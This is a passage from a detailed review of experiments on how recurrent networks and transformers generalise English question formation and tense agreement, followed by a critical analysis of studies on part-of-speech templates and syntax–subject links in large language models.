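All six kinds of network chose the main auxiliary significantly more often in the language with agreement. Agreement here is a cue to a different rule, whereas in the tests on Wikipedia sentences it was the rule the networks had to learn.

One of the statements in this language is "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks". The main auxiliary, "do", agrees with "walruses", although "newt" is closer. In the other language, any auxiliary can follow any noun, so the form of the main auxiliary doesn't indicate its subject. With agreement, a network that identifies the noun an auxiliary agrees with can narrow the four auxiliaries down to two. To do this reliably, it has to treat "that the newt does confuse" as a unit inside the subject, and it needs the same unit to find the auxiliary that should move.

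Part of the improvement could have a simpler explanation. Every training question in this language begins with an auxiliary that agrees with the subject, so a network might learn only to begin with one that agrees, and choose at random when both do. Both auxiliaries agreed with the subject in every test sentence, so number alone couldn't identify the right one. But choosing at random would still be right half the time, whereas the first-auxiliary rule is always wrong on these sentences. The two languages also use different auxiliaries, so agreement isn't the only difference between them.

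### Small changes to the network

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) used similar sentences with agreement and looked more closely at architecture, comparing two kinds of attention. Location-based attention, used in the 2018 study, selects positions without regard to the words in them, while content-based attention takes the words into account. The table gives the percentage of withheld questions that began with the main auxiliary, as a median over 100 starting points.

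| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the ordinary test | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Switching from location-based to content-based attention moved simple networks towards the main-clause rule but moved GRUs towards the first-auxiliary rule. The starting point also mattered, with scores ranging from 17 to 90 percent among simple networks with content-based attention.

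The LSTM's consistent preference for the first auxiliary may come from its ability to count. A GRU has a more limited ability to count because its values stay between −1 and 1. Counting words tracks their positions, which could make a rule about position easier to learn. To test this, McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's cell to the same range, which raised how often it chose the main auxiliary with location-based attention from 5 to 43 percent. Removing the limit from a GRU lowered its rate from 78 to 54 percent. Both changes were in the predicted direction, though the modified LSTM still chose the main auxiliary less than half the time.

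### A second task and a network built on trees

A network could also move the main auxiliary for reasons specific to this task. The researchers therefore added another task, in which networks change a statement from the past to the present tense. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", a network that uses phrase structure produces "swims", while one that uses the nearest noun produces "swim". The training data again contained only sentences for which both rules give the same answer.

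On this task, every ordinary recurrent network used the nearest noun, with median scores between 0 and 4 percent on the sentences that distinguish the two rules. The GRU with location-based attention scored 0, so its success with questions did not come from a general preference for phrase structure.

One design passed both tests: a GRU that combines words in the order given by the sentence's correct phrase structure and generates its output the same way. It scored 99 percent on questions and 94 percent on tense, and it got 69 percent of the withheld questions entirely right. With incorrect trees, in which every phrase branches to the right, its scores fell to 5 and 7 percent. An ordinary GRU that read the correct structure as brackets in the text scored 35 and 0 percent. As in Kuncoro's experiment with bracketed text, adding the structure to the input helped much less than building the network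 around it.

These figures measure which rule a network adopts when its training data fit both, not which rules it can learn. When McCoy and colleagues included training examples that fit only one rule, ordinary and tree-based GRUs both learned whichever rule those examples supported, with 100 percent accuracy on the first word.

The 2020 paper also weakened the case for agreement as a cue. In one experiment, GRUs learned both tasks together, but only one task's training data included examples that distinguished the two rules. Including such examples for tense did not help with questions, where the networks scored 1 percent even when both tasks used the same auxiliaries. Including them for questions raised the tense score to 99 percent, but the researchers think this happened because the question data contained sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", which demonstrate the agreement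 rule directly. In 2018 they had suggested that cues in the language and the right network might be enough for human-like generalization, but in 2020 they concluded that it may require syntactic structure in the architecture.

### Changing only the copied sentences

Experiments with transformers show that the training data can determine which rule wins. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the training questions the same and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. They compared two types:

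- centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb: "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"
- right-branching, with any relative clause at the end: "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait"

Six-layer transformers, trained from 50 random starting points on each version, strongly favoured the main-clause rule when the copied statements were all centre-embedded. When the statements were all right-branching, or when there was no copying task, none of the 50 models learned that rule. All the models still got every ordinary test question right.

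Copying a statement doesn't show which auxiliary to move, so the effect must be indirect. Qin and colleagues argue that in right-branching sentences a verb usually follows its subject closely, so a model can link the two with 2-grams. A relative clause of varying length between them prevents this, so the model does better if it represents phrases. It can then apply the same representation to questions.

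Small changes in the mix of statements can change which rule a model learns. In a set of 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements, making just 1 percent of the statements right-branching made models noticeably less likely to learn the main-clause rule. When 99 percent were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, the models always learned the first-auxiliary rule. When all were right-branching, the models followed neither rule and scored about 25 percent, roughly what random guessing among four auxiliaries would give.

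### Runs that do not settle

With mixed data, many models switched back and forth between the rules during training. Qin and colleagues saved each model every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change in its accuracy on the deciding questions:

    instability = average over checkpoints of |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous checkpoint|

A model whose accuracy alternates between 20 and 80 percent from one checkpoint to the next has an instability of 60 points. Its accuracy on ordinary questions can stay at 100 percent, so a standard test would not reveal the instability.

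The runs that settled did so at either 0 or 100 percent, and the same mix of data could produce both results, so an average over such runs doesn't describe any actual model. Scoring each answer as right or wrong can create such groups artificially, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that runs on a counting task still fell into two groups when the measure was continuous.

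The number of different sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements also mattered. With fewer than five, training was stable but the models memorised. A model trained on only one structure applied the main-clause rule to that structure and similar ones, and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50 the models reliably learned the rule.

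The tense task gave a similar result. When only 5 percent of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on sentences that distinguish between the two rules, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". By 50 percent, most models passed on both types of sentence. These were ordinary transformers, with no trees or brackets, so a network doesn't need syntactic structure in its architecture to pass both tasks.

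### Adding a stack

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tried a middle option between an ordinary network and one that receives the correct trees. They gave networks a stack and let them learn how to use it from plain sentences. A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out, which suits nested phrases. For example, a reader can store "my walrus", deal with "that will eat", and then return to "my walrus". Kuncoro's phrase-building network also had a stack, but it learned from parsed sentences.

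Training works by small adjustments, so the network can't simply choose between adding an item, removing one and doing nothing. In the simpler of the two designs, the network gives each action a weight. If the weights are 0.7 for adding, 0.2 for doing nothing and 0.1 for removing, the new top of the stack is 0.7 of the new item, 0.2 of the old top and 0.1 of the item below it. The other, nondeterministic design follows all possible sequences of actions at once, so the network can consider several readings of a sentence.

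DuSell and Cotterell trained five networks of each kind on McCoy's question task, each with about 200,000 adjustable weights. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that a transformer assigned to each output for the withheld questions.

| Transformer | Main auxiliary first | Whole question, main-clause rule | Whole question, first-auxiliary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 64.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
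| One nondeterministic stack | 73.2 | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 86.2 | 19.1 | 6.7 |

The transformer without a stack seems to prefer the main-clause rule when judged by the first word alone, but it prefers the other rule when judged by whole questions. Adding a single stack reversed this, although results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points around a mean of 31.8 percent.

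The stack did not create a preference for phrase structure on every task. In a version of the tense task that used the auxiliary "do", all the transformers still favoured the nearest noun, though the best, again the one with a single nondeterministic stack, came close to an even split.

The experiment shows almost nothing about LSTMs, because they failed the ordinary test. Without a stack, they got 0.3 percent of ordinary outputs right, and the best version with a stack got 11.8 percent. DuSell and Cotterell suggest that a state of fixed size can't hold enough of the sentence to copy it. That can't be the whole reason, since the 2018 LSTM without attention had the same limitation and scored 99.9 percent. It had 256 units for reading and another 256 for writing, whereas the limit of 200,000 weights leaves room for only about 90 units in each of the newer LSTM's three layers.

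### Text closer to what children hear

All these experiments used artificial sentences. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10 to 100 million words of real text. One set of texts combined transcribed speech with simple writing to approximate what children hear and read, and the other came from Wikipedia.

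The tests use pairs of sentences, as BLiMP does. One pair is "Can the man the boy did see explain?" and "Did the man the boy see can explain?" The tests also cover three other patterns that linguists have used to argue for innate knowledge: what words like "herself" can refer to, which parts of a sentence a "who" or "what" question can ask about, and when "want to" can become "wanna".

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers do better than chance on all four patterns after 10 million words, that LSTMs need 50 million words of more complex text, and that 5-gram models fail even with 100 million. Their LSTM results fall slightly short of this conclusion. After 50 million words of Wikipedia, the LSTMs averaged 52.0 percent on "wanna", which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. They were significantly above chance on all four patterns only at 100 million words.

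For question formation, the order of the models is different. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Training text | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-level, 10 million words | 55.0 | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| Child-level, 50 million | 54.1 | 48.2 | 50.1 |
| Child-level, 100 million | 51.9 | 45.1 | 57.5 |
| Wikipedia, 10 million | 61.0 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Wikipedia, 50 million | 58.7 | 53.9 | 57.7 |
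| Wikipedia, 100 million | 60.4 | 53.8 | 47.0 |

The LSTMs got worse with more child-level text and ended up preferring the ungrammatical question more often than not. The 5-gram model beat both networks at 100 million words, although it can't use phrase structure. It may have detected unlikely sequences such as "see can". By Kodner and Gupta's standard, scores of 55 or 60 percent are therefore poor evidence that a transformer has learned the main-clause rule. The 5-gram model failed overall largely because of words like "herself", where it scored below chance on child-level text.

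In some versions of the child-level text, the researchers removed questions with a relative clause in the subject, which made up about 0.22 percent of sentences. This didn't lower the transformers' accuracy on questions, but their accuracy was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall. Children do much better on comparable amounts of language. In Crain and Nakayama's study, children aged three to about four and a half formed 38 percent of such questions correctly, and an older group, who were under six, formed 80 percent correctly.

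A model can learn the distinction from enough text. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 percent. GPT-5.4 scored between 96.8 and 99.8 percent on the three types of question, though the researchers asked it which sentence was grammatical instead of comparing probabilities.

### Do the data or the architecture choose the rule?

Qin's experiments are the best evidence that cues in the data can be enough to determine which rule a model learns. The architecture stayed the same and no training question favoured either rule, but changing which statements the models copied switched them from one rule to the other. That rules out the strong claim that a learner needs built-in phrase structure.

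But the same kind of cue did not work for LSTMs. The 2018 training data contained nearly 30,000 centre-embedded statements, which in one language also showed agreement, yet most LSTMs moved the first auxiliary. Results on the middle-word task suggested that the regularities of language help an LSTM learn a rule about position. In question formation, LSTMs seem biased towards such a rule even when the language contains evidence for another.

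The two experiments also trained their networks differently, so architecture may not explain the difference. Qin's transformers had to predict every word, including those of the original statement. After "My unicorn who doesn't sing", a model that connects the next auxiliary to "unicorn" makes a better prediction, so training rewards it for tracking phrase structure. McCoy's networks had to predict only the output, and when copying they could get the auxiliary from the statement they had just read. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kabir Ahuja and others, who found that transformers learned the main-clause rule only when trained to predict all the words.

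Training LSTMs to predict every word of Qin's data would distinguish between the two explanations. The networks would need to be large enough to pass the ordinary test, which DuSell and Cotterell's were not, and the researchers would need to train them from dozens of starting points. If the LSTMs moved the main auxiliary when the copied statements were centre-embedded, then the training method McCoy's team used would explain much of the earlier failure. If they still moved the first auxiliary, that would be good evidence that the LSTM itself favours rules based on position.

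## Part-of-speech patterns in large language models

Transformers have replaced LSTMs in most language software and train on far more text. Researchers have recently looked at whether transformers still depend on surface cues such as the order of parts of speech. A model trained on many questions like "Where is Paris located?" could learn to answer any question with that structure with the name of a country, regardless of the words in it.

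A syntactic template represents such a structure as a sequence of part-of-speech tags:

| a | romantic | comedy | about | a | corporate | executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT | JJ | NN | IN | DT | JJ | NN |

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) define a template as a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. They searched for sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most common. One of their examples, "a humorous insight into the perceived class", has the tags DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN, where DT stands for a determiner, JJ for an adjective, NN for a singular noun and IN for a preposition. Phrases can have the same tags even if they share very few words.

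### Templates in the text that models write

In that study, several language models summarised film reviews. On average, 95 percent of their summaries contained at least one six-tag template, compared with 46 percent of summaries written by people. Length explains some of the gap, because a longer summary is more likely to contain a template. The human summaries had 0.040 templates per word and GPT-4o's had 0.041, but those from Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters had 0.151. In reviews of medical evidence, which people also write formulaically, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did.

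The researchers traced the templates of one model, OLMo, to its public training text. They tagged a sample of 10 billion tokens and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. About 75 percent of OLMo's templates were on the list, compared with 34 percent of randomly chosen non-template sequences. The abstract gives 35 percent for human-written text. Part of this gap is to be expected, since a sequence that recurs in one collection of English is likely to be common in another.

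OLMo appears to have learned the templates early. At the first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, its perplexity was about 200 on text that matched a template and about 500 on other six-word sequences. But perplexity depends on the words as well as their parts of speech, so the model may have learned common phrases rather than the templates.

Later studies also find that models write with less grammatical variety than people. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) prompted open models to rewrite text from Wikipedia, news and a forum for simple explanations. Most of the properties they measured, such as sentence length and the depth of phrase structure, varied less in the models' versions, and extreme values were rarer. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that news articles by people use a wider range of constructions than articles by older or newer models.

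A model could write in stock patterns and still answer questions by their meaning. This is hard to test on ordinary text because structure and subject matter vary together. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares how much people and models reuse the grammar of the previous line in a conversation, and warns that some of the overlap may come from staying on the same topic.

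### One wording for each kind of fact

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) therefore built training data with a controlled link between structure and subject matter. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of Wikipedia facts. The pairs covered 17 kinds of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, in four subject areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template and wording, which indicated only that the two things were associated.

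They then fine-tuned (further trained) OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 of these sentences. The models had to supply the last item, such as "France". For country facts, the tag sequence after "Paris" was VBZ RB VBN TO VB DT JJ NN IN, which begins with a verb, an adverb and a past participle. The table shows the training wording and four versions used only for testing.

| Version | Text before the answer |
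|---|---|
| Training wording | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and |

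All versions except the paraphrase keep the tag sequence. The researchers also tested each pair with a template from another subject area. With the genre template, for example, the prompt becomes "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with", and the right answer is still "France".

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow requests. "Own" means the template that the model saw with that kind of fact, and "borrowed" means a template from another area.

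| Version | 1B, own | 1B, borrowed | 7B, own | 7B, borrowed | 13B, own | 13B, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

Accuracy fell from 92–94 percent with the model's own training wording to 40–51 percent with borrowed wording. With borrowed wording, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did not do much better than base models. With their own training wording, the models scored almost as well on antonyms as on synonyms. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a link between syntax and subject area, and that syntax can override meaning.

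### Tags or words?

The random-word results count against the first conclusion if "syntax" means the tag sequence. These prompts have the right word classes in the right order, yet the models got only 13 to 24 percent of them right. They also did slightly worse with their own tag sequence than with a borrowed one, at all three sizes. If the models used the sequence to work out which kind of fact to supply, they should have done better with their own.

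The prompts, like nonce sentences, may have failed because they were so strange, and that could have hidden an effect of the tags. Even so, the experiment provides no positive evidence of such an effect, and the familiar tag sequence was not enough to produce a right answer. It was not necessary either, since the 13-billion-parameter model got 84 percent of the paraphrases right, and these keep the meaning but change the tag sequence.

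The antonym results are weaker evidence that the models ignored meaning than they first appear, because of how the prompts are worded. One prompt contains the double negative "lack a superficial detachment", and a city that lacks detachment from France is connected to it. Another begins "Common ignorance suggests", followed by the claim that the two things rarely connect, which also leaves room for a real connection. A model that understood these sentences could reasonably give the same answer as before.

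The antonym prompt for countries also keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" in place from the training wording, while the random-word prompt keeps only "to". A model could have recognised the wording from these function words, much as shuffled sentences with their function words intact primed Kodner and Gupta's LSTMs. To separate this cue from the tag sequence, the researchers would need prompts that keep the sequence but replace only the function words, and others that replace only the content words with random ones.

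The training data could not have separated the tags from the words either. Each template had its own words, which identified the kind of fact as reliably as the tags did.

The paper's best-known example, in which a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is unrepresentative. Accuracy on random words in their own template never exceeded 28 percent in either the instruction-tuned or the base models. "Where" and "quickly" also have different tags in the researchers' tag set (WRB for question adverbs, RB for others), so the nonsense question matches "Where is Paris located?" only if all adverbs count as one class. Paris is also so closely associated with France that a model might answer from the name alone.

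Adam Zewe, reporting on the study for MIT News, used this question as his main illustration and wrote that models "often" answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. In the experiment, the smallest instruction-tuned model did so roughly one time in four, and the largest roughly one time in eight. Jessy Li, who praises the work in his article as an outside researcher, co-authored the 2024 study of templates.

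### Why a borrowed wording lowers the score

Memorised pairs alone can't explain the large drop with borrowed wordings, because the pairs were the same with both wordings. But they may explain the 40 to 51 percent that the models still got right.

Some of the drop could come from any change of wording. For the smallest model, a paraphrase lowered accuracy from 93 to 53 percent, nearly as far as a borrowed wording did (42 percent). But the 13-billion-parameter model scored 84 percent on unfamiliar paraphrases and only 40 percent with borrowed wordings, which it had learned with another kind of fact. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had taught the models to associate wordings with kinds of fact.

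It is less clear that the models made a mistake. "Associated with" could mean almost anything, and the researchers deliberately chose wordings that gave no hint of the subject area. During training, only the sentence pattern indicated that a sentence about Paris should end with a country. A model that then completed a borrowed pattern with a different kind of fact was following a regularity in its training data.

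One set of sentences shows how hard such answers are to interpret. "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" borrows its wording from training sentences about what type of thing something is. The expected answer was "Spain", but the model wrote "province", which is the kind of answer this wording was used for in training. "Province" is also better English, since "its corresponding Spain" is ungrammatical. For "Tarn-et-Garonne", a French department, the model completed the same wording with "river" instead of "France". In sentences like these, the borrowed wording would have made the expected answer less likely even without the fine-tuning.

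A control group would help separate these causes. The researchers could fine-tune the same models on the same facts, but use every wording equally often with every kind of fact. If accuracy were then high with all the wordings, the correlation in the original data would explain the drop. If accuracy were still low with some wordings, the sentences themselves would be the cause. The experiment shows that models can learn a link that the experimenters built into the data, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training data contain a link this strong.

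### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues looked for the link in models they had not fine-tuned, using FlanV2, a collection of tasks that each come with a fixed set of prompt wordings. One task, Sentiment140, is to label a tweet positive, negative or neutral. Another, E-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

They had no record of which wording a model had seen with which example, so they inferred it from the model's answers. They counted a wording as "in-domain" for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and "cross-domain" if not. They left out examples that the model got right with every wording, then tested new versions of the wordings in both groups.

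The table shows percent accuracy on Sentiment140. The number before each arrow is for versions of wordings that had worked, and the number after is for versions of wordings that had failed.

| Model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
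| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |

This method would show some drop across the arrow even without a learned link. Suppose a model finds one wording clear and another confusing, for reasons unrelated to subject areas. A synonym version of the clear wording will tend to work and a synonym version of the confusing one will tend to fail, which is the same pattern a learned link would produce.

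The results also differ between models. By the researchers' criteria, a link between syntax and subject area should produce high scores on antonyms and random words with wordings that had worked, followed by a large drop. OLMo-2 scored only 46 percent on antonyms and 15 percent on random words. High scores on synonyms but low scores on antonyms and random words are closer to what the researchers expect from a link between particular words and a subject area. OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks.

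Llama-4-Maverick did much better on random words than on synonyms, which would be unexpected under any account of the cue. This may be because the samples were very small. Its four scores before the arrows are all multiples of one-sixth, and its four scores after the arrows are all multiples of one-ninth. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit multiples of one-eighth before the arrows and one-ninth after them, and GPT-4o's fit multiples of one-sixteenth and one-fourteenth. If each score comes from 6 to 16 items, changing one answer would move it by 6 to 17 points.

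Results on the other tasks are just as mixed. On a common-sense task, OLMo-2's accuracy with random words fell from 42 to 9 percent, as expected if there is a link to word classes, but its accuracy with synonyms was only 33 percent to begin with. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on antonyms rose from 47 to 70 percent.

Shaib and colleagues also consider whether a model has memorised entities. For example, it may have learned that Paris goes with France and answer "France" however the question is worded. They suggest this explanation for Llama-4-Maverick on E-SNLI, where its scores hardly differed between wordings that had worked and wordings that had failed (84 and 81 percent with synonyms, 60 and 56 percent with random words). But E-SNLI has no such pairs. Each answer is one of three labels, so the model would have to remember individual examples with their labels. It might instead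 have recognised the task from the two sentences in the prompt, and then the wording of the question would matter little.

Something similar could explain why GPT-4o-mini ignored the word "not". When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet and then given the three labels, it answered that the attitude was positive. The tweet and labels alone suggest an ordinary sentiment question. The negative question also has a different tag sequence from the plain one, because "not" is an adverb.

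The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. They didn't study reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also report that links between syntax and subject area can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

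### More than one wording

If the link comes from training data with too few patterns per subject area, more patterns should weaken it. Shaib and colleagues recommend adding patterns but did not test this. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning with one prompt wording per dataset from fine-tuning with several, and studies methods of the second type. Some of these methods compare a model's outputs for different wordings of the same example, so all the wordings must have the same correct answer.

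That would break the perfect match between wording and kind of fact in the 2025 experiment, but it wouldn't necessarily vary the word classes. "Is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" and its synonym version use different words but have the same tag sequence, so a developer who wanted to remove a part-of-speech cue would have to check the tags as well as the words.

### What carries over to LSTMs

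OLMo-2, Llama-4 and GPT-4o are all transformers, and neither study by Shaib's teams tested an LSTM. The point about training data carries over best, because when a wording always goes with one kind of answer, learning that link lowers the loss for any model trained to predict the answer, including an LSTM.

The size of the effect may differ in an LSTM, which would have to hold the wording in its fixed-size state. OLMo-2 was also trained on trillions of words before it was fine-tuned on the artificial sentences, so its results reflect an interaction between that prior knowledge and the fine-tuning. The LSTMs in the agreement studies were trained on tens of millions of words.

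Shibata and colleagues found that LSTMs learn word classes, but this doesn't show that the models choose answers by matching a whole sequence of part-of-speech tags.

Gulordava's nonce sentences come closest to testing this, since they also keep the tags and change the words. Her LSTMs lost only 7 to 14 points on them, while OLMo-2 lost about 70 or more on random words. The two tests differ too much to compare the architectures. Gulordava's program kept the function words, and the remaining grammar was enough to determine the right verb form. The OLMo-2 test changed most of the function words too, and it required facts that can't be worked out from grammar, such as which country Paris is in.

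A fairer test would give each kind of fact one tag sequence and fill it with different words in every training sentence, so that only the tags predicted the kind of answer. Experimenters could train an LSTM and a transformer on the same sentences, then compare their results when each kind of fact appears in its own tag sequence and in one borrowed from another kind, using words that neither model had seen in those positions. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable kind of material, a set of 2,098 natural sentences that share 96 tag sequences, with at least five sentences per sequence.

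The role of word classes in the middle-word task is unknown because Liu and colleagues did not vary them separately. Their 5-word chunks preserved both short tag sequences and the words themselves, so either might explain why the network could then handle longer inputs. Templates could only have helped during training, since the test sequences were random.
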